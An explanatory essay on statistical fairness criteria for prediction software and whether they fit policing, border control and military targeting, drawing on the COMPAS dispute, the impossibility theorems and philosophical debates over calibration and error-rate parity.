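# Do Civilian Fairness Criteria Apply to AI Used in Policing, Border Control and War?

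## What do the main fairness criteria require, and where did they come from?

Statistical fairness criteria are conditions for judging whether software that makes predictions about people treats different groups fairly. They compare the predictions with what turned out to be true and require some rate, such as the rate of false alarms, to be the same for women and men, or for Black and white people. Computer scientists and statisticians developed most of them for lending, hiring and the criminal courts. The same criteria may not suit police forces, border agencies and armies, which also use software to pick people out, but where the result may be an arrest, a refusal of entry or an attack.

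In January 2026 police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at a house in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Face-matching software had linked footage of the burglar to a custody photograph that police had only because they had wrongly arrested Choudhury in 2021 (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). Choudhury thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him. Thames Valley Police say their officers also compared the faces by eye, and they deny that the arrest was unlawful.

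A month earlier, research for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had measured the software's mistakes. At certain settings, its false positive rate (roughly, how often it returns a match when there is none to find) was 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. Nobody can tell from these percentages whether the disparity caused this arrest. The disparity looks unfair, but the remedy is less clear. One could require the same false positive rate for every group, or require that a match be equally likely to be correct whoever is in the picture, but most systems cannot meet both requirements.

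A coercive state function is a task in which the state may use or threaten force against a person, such as arrest, search, refusal of entry, detention or attack. In policing, software helps officers decide whom to stop, search or arrest. In border control, it helps officers decide whom to question, detain or turn back. In war, it helps commanders decide whom or what to attack.

### Predictions, outcomes and error rates

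A classifier is a program that sorts people by whether they have some property. A bank may use one to predict who will default on a loan, and a police force may use one to judge whether a photograph shows the burglar. The program flags some people, and the truth about each person, or at least some record of it, becomes available later. Like most of the literature, *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) starts from the two-by-two table that compares the program's flags with those recorded outcomes.

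| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Lacks the property | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

Many classifiers first produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the program flags a person. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which tested the British police system, describes two settings, which control how many of the closest photographs a search returns and how similar a photograph must be to be returned. Raising a threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and users notice the change in results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British forces successfully lobbied to use a face-matching system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

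Four measures can be calculated directly from the table. In the right-hand column, the property is "will default on the loan", and the bank refuses everyone the program flags.

| Measure | Formula | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / everyone in the group | Share of applicants who would default |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of good payers whom the bank refuses |
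| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of defaulters to whom the bank lends |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of refused applicants who would really have defaulted |

The detection rate is the share of people with the property whom the program finds, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Evaluators of British police face recognition use other names for the same ideas. The *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a "true positive identification rate" for people who are on a watchlist and a "false positive identification rate" for people who are not.

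The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they have different denominators. Suppose a bank refuses 10 of the 1,000 applicants who would repay. Its false positive rate is 1%. If it refused 20 people altogether, half of its refusals were mistakes, so its positive predictive value is 50%. Berk and colleagues call the share of predictions that are wrong "conditional use error", because an official using a tool knows the prediction but not yet the outcome.

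### What each criterion asks for

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the program to flag the same share of each group, so (TP + FP) / (everyone in the group) must be equal across groups. It suits hiring and university admission, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to take people in equal proportion from different groups (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). The usual complaint is that the formula does not consider whether the predictions are right. If 30% of one group and 10% of another will default, a program that identified every defaulter and nobody else would violate statistical parity. Hedden (2021) reports in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers widely reject the criterion for this reason.

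Equalized odds requires the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and the false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), to be the same for each group. Among applicants who would repay, the refusal rate should be the same in every group, and the same applies among applicants who would default. According to Hedden, the name comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, and the underlying idea is that people who behave the same way should, on balance, get the same prediction. Chouldechova calls nearly the same requirement "error rate balance". Differences in base rates do not count against a program under this criterion, because it only compares applicants who would have the same outcome.

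Another criterion is equal positive predictive value, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. It requires TP / (TP + FP) to be the same in each group, so that a refusal is as likely to be justified for a woman as for a man.

Calibration within groups applies to scores, before anyone sets a threshold. In every group, x per cent of the people given a score of x per cent must have the property being predicted, so P(has the property | score = x, group) = x for every score and every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, people using the scores have a reason to treat groups differently. If 10 in every hundred women and 30 in every hundred men with a score of 20 per cent defaulted, a loan officer would have good reason to consider the applicant's sex as well as the score, and to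 treat men and women with the same score differently. The criterion is older than machine learning. Chouldechova notes that it is an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where a calibrated test is considered free from "predictive bias".

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity when a threshold is used to decide who gets flagged. One group's flagged members may score just above the threshold and another's far above it, so the average risk of the people flagged differs between the groups even though every score is accurate. This is one reason the list of criteria keeps growing. Hedden sets out eleven, all functions of predictions and outcomes. Whether fairness requires any of them is a question for moral philosophy.

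### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate dates from May 2016, when ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). *Machine Bias* investigated COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime, based on 137 questions. Staff answer some of these from criminal records, and defendants answer the rest. The questions cover matters such as friends' drug use, a parent's time in jail and trouble at school, but none is about race.

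The journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts by race and treats a score of 5 or above as a flag. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
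| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues based their charge of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to be labelled lower-risk. By this standard, which is effectively equalized odds though they did not use the term, COMPAS was biased against Black people.

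Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, rejected the conclusion. In the full title of its *Response to ProPublica*, the company claims to demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity". The last row of the table shows the basis for the predictive parity claim. When COMPAS labelled someone higher risk, the label was right about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The company also argued that the error rates the journalists had relied on were of no practical use to people working in a criminal justice agency, presumably because a judge knows the score but cannot know who will reoffend. ProPublica reviewed the company's paper and stood by its findings.

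The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the journalists had ignored the established test for bias, which comes from educational testing, though they were not defending COMPAS as such. They ran that test on the same data. Among defendants rated low risk, police rearrested 29% of white people and 35% of Black people. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated, at least in the sense that a given rating went with similar rearrest rates in both groups. Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium and high scores together, but this matters less than it might seem, because Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remains when only scores above 7 count as high risk.

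Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, re-examined the files behind the two-year figures, which many later researchers had reused, and found an important data error. The counts still illustrate well how the measures behave, but they are an unreliable guide to how many people in Broward County reoffended.

In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) say that the investigation and scandals such as an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men set off the wave of research on fairness in machine learning. That research has not produced an agreed definition of fairness. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

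The case that launched the field concerned jail. Broward County used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial, and ProPublica limited its sample to those people for that reason. Flores and colleagues considered this a misuse, because Northpointe had developed the scales for people already under supervision after their cases had ended. Elsewhere, judges used the scores in sentencing. Angwin and colleagues describe the Wisconsin judge in Paul Zilly's case, who looked at a COMPAS assessment that was "about as bad as it could be", rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail over a stolen lawnmower and some tools, and imposed two years in state prison. Calling fairness criteria "civilian" can therefore only mean that they developed outside war and security work, not that they developed where no one was using force.

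### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had calculated correctly. Within a year, separate papers showed how that was possible. When base rates differ between groups, the properties each side cited cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.

Chouldechova proves this for a yes-or-no flag, and the proof needs only the definitions above. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p.

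1. The number of people with the property is pN. The program finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. By definition PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The number of people without the property is (1 − p)N, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).
4. Putting the first two results into the third, N cancels out and leaves

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

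If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first is not, so their false positive rates must differ. The only notable exception is a program whose flags are never wrong, because PPV is then 1 and the right-hand side is zero for both groups.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, with base rates of 40% in A and 20% in B. In both groups, the program's positive predictive value and detection rate are 75%.

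| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (TP) | 300 | 150 |
| All people flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 100 | 50 |
| People without the property | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/600 = 16.7% | 50/800 = 6.25% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the property in both groups, and the program flags the same share of those who have it. Yet someone in group A who lacks the property is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who lacks it. Statistical parity fails too, since the program flags 40% of A and 20% of B.

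Lowering group A's false positive rate to 6.25% means giving up either equal positive predictive values or the 75% detection rate. If detection stays at 75%, the positive predictive value in A would have to rise to about 89%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of A than against a member of B. If the positive predictive value stays at 75%, the detection rate in A would have to fall to about 28%, and the program would find about 112 of the 400 people instead of 300.

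The Broward County figures fit the same equation. The value of p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Putting in the other rates from ProPublica's counts gives false positive rates of 44.8% and 23.5%, exactly as observed. The equation alone does not require a gap that large; part of it comes from COMPAS's much higher detection rate for Black defendants (72% against 52%).

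Chouldechova then works out how the gap affects people when a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend on average about 6.4 days longer there than white defendants who would not reoffend.

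Predictive values can also differ when error rates are equal. Berk and colleagues show this with invented parole figures. Half of 1,000 women fail on parole, as do two-thirds of 1,500 men. The program has false positive and false negative rates of 40% for both sexes, so it fully satisfies equalized odds. But a prediction of failure is correct for 60% of the women who receive one and 75% of the men, solely because a larger share of the men fail.

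Kleinberg and colleagues' result covers scores as well as flags. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people who have the property, and the same average score in each group for people who lack it. The two conditions on average scores generalise equal error rates to scores that don't yet have a threshold. They prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

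A short calculation shows why. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the property and y the average score of people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). The other fairness conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, this is possible only when x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone with the property must score 100% and everyone else must score zero.

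Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a program that gave everyone the group average as a score would then pass all three tests without helping its users distinguish one person from another. Settling for near-equality does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. The size of the conflict in practice depends on the numbers, which are quite different when almost nobody has the property, as in a search for terrorists. The theorem makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so a border officer who assigned each traveller a probability by instinct would face the same constraint as the software.

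## Does fairness require any of these criteria?

The conflict between the criteria is a dilemma only if fairness requires all of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that it requires at most one, calibration within groups. On that view, the error rates ProPublica found do not show that COMPAS was unfair.

Hedden asks only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of a group they belong to. The argument has three premises.

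1. A certain method of predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
2. That method can violate every one of the eleven criteria except calibration within groups.
3. If a perfectly fair method can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

It follows that fairness requires none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration. The second premise is arithmetic and the third only states what "require" means, so critics have concentrated on whether a result about coins matters for people.

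### Coins and rooms

Everyone in a population receives a weighted coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then separately assigned at random to Room A or Room B. A predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and flags anyone who scores above 0.5 as a "heads person". It does not use room assignment, and no other method would do better on average.

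In Room A, 12 people hold coins labelled 0.75 and 8 hold coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people hold coins labelled 0.6 and 10 hold coins labelled 0.4. Suppose each group's share of heads exactly matches its label. In Room A, 9 of the 12 flagged people and 1 of the 8 others get heads. In Room B, 6 of the 10 flagged people and 4 of the 10 others get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
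| Share flagged | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates statistical parity, equalized odds, equal positive predictive value and every other criterion on the list except calibration. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the impossibility theorems don't explain these violations. They occur because Room A's coins are easier to predict. A coin labelled 0.125 lands tails seven times in eight on average, while a Room B coin labelled 0.6 is close to a fair coin. Error rates therefore depend on how predictable a group's members are, as well as on how the predictor treats them.

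Calibration is still satisfied because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room. Chance could skew the results in a small sample, so Hedden states all the criteria in terms of expected results.

Attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions would not make the method unfair to either room, which answers the objection that nothing unfair can happen when nothing is at stake. Race does differ from being in a room, since nobody has suffered historical oppression for being in Room A and the room has no effect on the coin. Hedden grants these differences but replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness requires.

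### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a wrongly flagged person could complain about. Anyone who acts on a risk score will make mistakes, and the choice of threshold reflects how bad they think each kind of mistake is. If correct decisions cost nothing, Long's formula for the threshold that minimises expected harm reduces to

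**threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)**

If wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, a judge should detain only people whose risk is above 80%. Long treats this as a simplification, partly because needless detention may violate a person's rights, and it is unclear how to count a rights violation in such a calculation.

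Miscalibration matters on this account because it changes the threshold without the judge noticing. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and the judge detains everyone who scores 8 or more. The judge is in effect using a 60% threshold for Black defendants. By the formula, the judge is treating a wrongful detention as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful release when the defendant is Black, but four times as bad when the defendant is white. Black defendants have good reason to object to that difference, whatever the base rates are.

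Long argues that unequal false positive rates give nobody a similar complaint. For example, a teacher might mark papers from two classes. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
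| Of these, wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2/20 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, who deserved an A but got a B in the second class, complains that being in that class made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first class. The teacher would have marked his paper the same way there, and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. Long concludes that if a higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to prefer being in another group, they cannot complain that the rate is unfair to them.

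This reply assumes that the teacher looks only at the paper. If so, the A papers in the second class must have been harder to recognise, and moving Filbert would have changed nothing. But a teacher who expected worse work from the second class, and marked down borderline papers there, could produce the same table. Filbert would then have good reason to prefer the first class. The example shows that false positive rates can differ without unfairness, but we cannot tell from the rates alone whether a difference is fair.

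Long's other main objection is to the thresholds the criterion would require. When a calibrated score produces unequal false positive rates, equalising them means setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. In Broward County that would have kept some Black defendants out of jail. But if the county gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, the same rule would require Black defendants to show a higher risk than white defendants to get the money. Long thinks the criterion seemed right in the COMPAS case only because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one.

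Long also suggests why equal false positive rates seem so plausible. Suppose 150 people are eligible for a caving trip with 120 places. A fair organiser would give everyone the same chance of missing out, so the share of eligible people left behind should be the same for men and women. But the organiser knows who is eligible, whereas a judge does not know who would stay out of trouble if released.

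The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role. Her 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* considers the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. A much higher ratio for one group suggests that the system errs towards flagging its members and gives everyone else the benefit of the doubt. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The moral concern, as Loi and Heitz (2021) explain in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, is that the seriousness of mistakenly punishing someone, compared with mistakenly letting them off, should not depend on their group.

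A possible answer, based on Long's reasoning, is that the threshold shows how officials weigh the two mistakes, and ProPublica's analysis used the same threshold for everyone. The coin example supports this, because the predictor weighs mistakes identically in both rooms, yet the ratio is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B. But the example does not refute Hellman's view. As Hedden acknowledges, she does not say that fairness requires equal ratios, only that an unequal ratio may be evidence of unfairness.

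### Predictions from other people's data

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, accepts the logic of the coin argument but thinks it has limited relevance to machine learning. The coin predictor needs information about only one coin, whereas a machine-learning program learns from many other people and predicts what each new person will do from how similar people behaved. Fairness might still require equal error rates when a prediction about one person is based on the behaviour of others.

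Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies with a modified example in which the coins come from factory runs. All coins from a run have the same bias, and the labels are based on how earlier coins from that run landed. The predictor now relies on data from other coins, but it still seems fair. This answers the objection as stated, but people have no equivalent of a factory run to determine which of them are relevantly similar.

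This is a problem for calibration too. Its defenders often say that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that calibration for some of them does not determine what a score means for an individual. In Hu's invented example, a program gives many people a score of 8 out of 10. The table shows how many of them have the property the program predicts.

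| People who scored 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

If each cell contains the same number of people, the figure is 80% for Black people, for white people and for each age. An auditor who checked only race and age would miss that it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of having the property is 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three.

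Philosophers call the question of which figure to use the reference class problem, and they haven't agreed on a solution. Checking more groups helps, but only a program that makes no mistakes can be calibrated for every group, because the people a program gets wrong can always be defined as a group. Hu adds that if an official acts on the score alone, no statistic can show that the official treated Emily unfairly as a woman, as opposed to as a 20-year-old or as a young white woman. Hu's point undermines the narrow sense of unfairness that Hedden's argument relies on.

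The objection applies to any group statistic used to show how a program treats individuals, so it does not favor error rates over calibration. Calibration is still useful, because anyone about to act on a score of 8 would want to know that it has been much less reliable for women. But a calibration check for race shows less about how an individual is treated than the phrase "means the same thing" suggests.

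### Whether fairness requires even calibration

Loi and Heitz argue that fairness requires calibration for some uses of a score and not for others. They base their test on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's influential definition of discrimination. Roughly, to discriminate is to treat someone worse than another person because they belong to a socially important group. The treatment must also either be of a kind that leaves members of the group worse off than others, or come from hostility or a belief that they are inferior.

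In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service that gives each film a score, which they take to be their chance of enjoying it. Watching a film is worth +1 if they enjoy it and −1 if they dislike it, and skipping it is worth 0. If their chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If all values of p are equally common, someone with accurate scores gains an average of 0.25 per film scored. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob watches films he is likely to dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy. Men end up worse off than women, and the service discriminates against them.

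Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women make the same number of mistakes, but men's mistakes involve films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while women's involve films they had a 40% chance of enjoying. Each mistake leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In Loi and Heitz's other case, a judge uses a "high risk" or "low risk" label to decide on parole. The label has the same error rates for men and women, who reoffend at different rates, so a "high risk" label cannot be equally reliable for both. They count one unit of harm for each person the judge wrongly keeps in prison and no harm for anyone else. Men and women who would not reoffend then suffer the same harm on average, so the label does not discriminate, even though it is miscalibrated.

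The parole case is less convincing. The harm is equal only among people who would not reoffend. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of those who would not in each group. The judge then wrongly detains 12% of all men and 16% of all women, so women as a whole are worse off. The label may also come from a calibrated score with different thresholds for men and women. A defender of calibration could then say that the score itself was fair. Loi and Heitz reply that the label determines whether someone stays in prison.

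Fleisher has a simpler counterexample. A city wants to remove lead paint, which can poison children, and removal is cheap, so its program gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a score of 10 is more often correct for them than for white homeowners, which makes the program miscalibrated. Yet every house gets treated, and nobody has a reasonable complaint. The example shows that miscalibration can be harmless, although one could say that a score everyone receives is hardly a prediction.

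Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Fleisher describes an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank bases its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood. Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated by race. But most Black applicants live in poorer areas, and the bank chose this method to turn them away.

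### Fair predictions and unfair decisions

Even if a predictor is fair, someone can use its predictions unfairly. Hedden insists on separating the fairness of a predictor from the fairness of its use, and draws a comparison with charging drivers who enter a city at rush hour. The charge falls hardest on poorer people, but a government can keep it and cut their income tax instead of designing a complicated set of exemptions. Similarly, an agency can leave an accurate predictor alone and change the threshold, or a government can address the conditions that make the groups differ. These remedies may not be possible in practice. A company that sells software to a police department can advise it on how to use the predictions, but the department may ignore the advice. Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon a fair predictor because its use harms a disadvantaged group.

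In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that fairness is a property of an institution's whole decision-making system, including its staff, rules and appeals, and not of the algorithm alone.

Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they had not yet committed. Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan treats that as a failure to give people a proper way to challenge decisions. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no independent audit of whether such software can predict job performance. Even a program that flagged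 people at random would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds.

Kentucky's experience shows that a risk score may determine little of the outcome. After the state introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, the tool was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the tool by setting more lenient bail terms. But this example also suggests that "category error" is too strong. The algorithm's statistical properties were still worth measuring, because researchers had to rule out bias in the scores before they could attribute the gap to the judges' responses.

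### Definitions, necessary conditions or evidence

The criteria cannot all define fairness, since they usually conflict. No single criterion can define it either, because each can be met in cases that are plainly unfair. In the coin case, fairness does not require equal error rates. That case does not count against calibration, but the lead paint case casts doubt on whether fairness requires it. Some philosophers, including Loi, reply that each criterion is necessary only in certain contexts. Fleisher answers that one can keep the context fixed and still construct an exception. For example, equal error rates seem necessary when a school uses a program to decide which pupils need money to stay in education. If the school deliberately directed more of the money to Black pupils to redress past wrongs, the error rates would differ, yet the scheme could still be fair. That answer will not persuade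 anyone who rejects affirmative action.

The criteria are most defensible as evidence about whether a system is fair. Hedden allows that violating one may be a sign of unfairness, and Narayanan's textbook treats them as diagnostics that should not become constraints. Fleisher develops this idea into a procedure. An evaluator uses the relevant moral principles and what is known about the setting to work out what results a fair system would produce there, then compares them with the actual results. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, and further facts may explain it away or outweigh it. Changing the program until the results match may remove the evidence of unfairness without making the program any fairer.

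The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same result would be if the system were fair. When base rates differ, almost any calibrated score will produce unequal error rates, so the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is by itself only weak evidence that the scoring method is unfair. Fleisher nevertheless takes it as strong evidence of injustice in the wider system, because the difference in rearrest rates reflects unequal opportunities, biased policing or both. The gap in the British face-matching results is harder to explain if the system is fair. That software compares faces rather than estimating who is likely to offend, so differences in crime rates alone would not make false positives so much more common for Black faces than for white ones. An evaluator would still need to check the quality of the photographs, and how many faces from each group the database contained, before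 deciding what was at fault.

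## What changes when a positive prediction leads to force?

Coins, exam papers and film recommendations are useful test cases partly because so little happens to the people in them. When a positive prediction leads to a search, a detention or an airstrike, being flagged is itself a harm, and officials can make error rates equal by using force on more innocent people. People may also have a right to be left alone unless they do something to lose it, and those subjected to force may be foreigners. Each of these differences could be a reason to want other fairness criteria.

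### Which mistakes matter most

When a program selects families for housing assistance, the families with reason to complain are those it misses. In *Aequitas*, which describes a free toolkit for auditing bias, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) therefore match the fairness criterion to the use. Auditors should compare how often the program misses people in each group if the result is assistive, and compare false positives across groups if it is punitive, such as a housing inspection that can end in fines. In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) applies the same rule to language models that classify people.

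Arrest and attack are plainly on the punitive side, but the rule does not identify a single fairness measure for them. Saleiro and colleagues give two measures for punitive uses, the false positive rate and the share of flagged people who lack the property (one minus the positive predictive value). ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of these to use, so an auditor following the rule could still side with either of them.

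False negatives also matter more in policing than the word "punitive" suggests. If police miss someone carrying a knife, that person may stab somebody else, whereas a family missed by a housing program suffers the harm itself.

The cost-based threshold that Long uses depends on the relative costs of a false positive, c(FP), and a false negative, c(FN). If someone has the property with probability p, acting against them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(FP), and leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × c(FN). Acting has the lower expected cost when p is above c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN)).

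The costs in this table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Decision | c(FP) | c(FN) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a knife | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Lethal strike on a fighter who poses little immediate danger | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Lethal strike on a fighter who would otherwise kill ten people | 1 | 10 | 9% |

An officer who thinks that missing a knife is nine times as bad as a needless search should search anyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying one, even though most of those searches may find nothing. A commander who thinks that killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go should hold fire unless the target is at least 95% likely to be a fighter. But if the fighter is about to kill ten people, and the commander counts every death equally, the threshold drops to 1/11, which would allow the commander to kill someone who is 90% likely to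 be a civilian.

So high stakes alone do not make false positives matter most. If the harm from a mistaken attack and the harm from a miss both grow a thousandfold, the threshold stays the same, and in war the second can grow as fast as the first. Anyone who finds the 9% threshold appalling probably thinks the formula omits something, such as a right not to be killed that other people's safety cannot simply outweigh.

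The formula also treats correct decisions as free. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, count the cost of detention for everyone detained, including people who would have offended. Detention is then worthwhile only if

**risk > cost of detaining someone / benefit of preventing a crime**

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the threshold for detaining someone is a 50% chance that they would commit one. Long finds it plausible that pre-trial detention violates the rights even of people who would have been rearrested, yet those detentions count as successes under every error-rate criterion.

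None of this calls for equal false positive rates, but it could call for different thresholds if mistakes harm one group more than another. Long sees many reasons to believe that pre-trial detention harms Black defendants and their communities more, which might justify a higher threshold for them. That argument depends on how much harm detention does to each group, so it would hold even if base rates were identical.

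### Equality through more mistakes

A parity criterion limits the gap between two rates, but not how high they are. Suppose police search for 10,000 Black faces and 10,000 white faces, none of which has a true match. At the settings described earlier, the British face-matching software would return false matches for about 550 of the Black faces and 4 of the white ones. Police could close the gap by degrading the software until it returned false matches for 550 white faces too. This would put more innocent people under suspicion without making any Black person safer.

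In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down", a term from political philosophy for reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. They argue that many fairness methods level down in practice because most researchers define fairness simply as a smaller gap between groups.

Equalising error rates can do harm even if nobody deliberately makes the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel take the Broward County data and suppose that the right threshold for detention is a 25% risk of violent reoffending, so that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to set the threshold at about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text prints the two figures against the wrong groups, as its own discussion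 of who is harmed makes clear.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% go to jail although, by assumption, the benefit does not justify it. This is not pure levelling down, because some Black defendants go free. But if their victims mostly live nearby, Black communities suffer the harm from releasing them. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), proves that separate thresholds of this kind are optimal when false positive rates must be equal, so a better algorithm would not avoid the problem.

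A false positive rate can fall because police arrest more people. Suppose 1,000 defendants from one group would not reoffend, and a court wrongly detains 200 of them, a rate of 20%. Police then arrest another 1,000 low-risk members of the group for minor drug offences. The court releases them all, and none reoffends. The rate is now 10%, although the same 200 people are in jail and 1,000 more have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a case like this to show that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how a group is faring.

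Governments can also reach equality by extending a burden to more people. In 2001 Britain gave itself the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in 2004 that the power was disproportionate and discriminatory, because some British citizens posed the same threat but did not face detention. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which allowed curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality.

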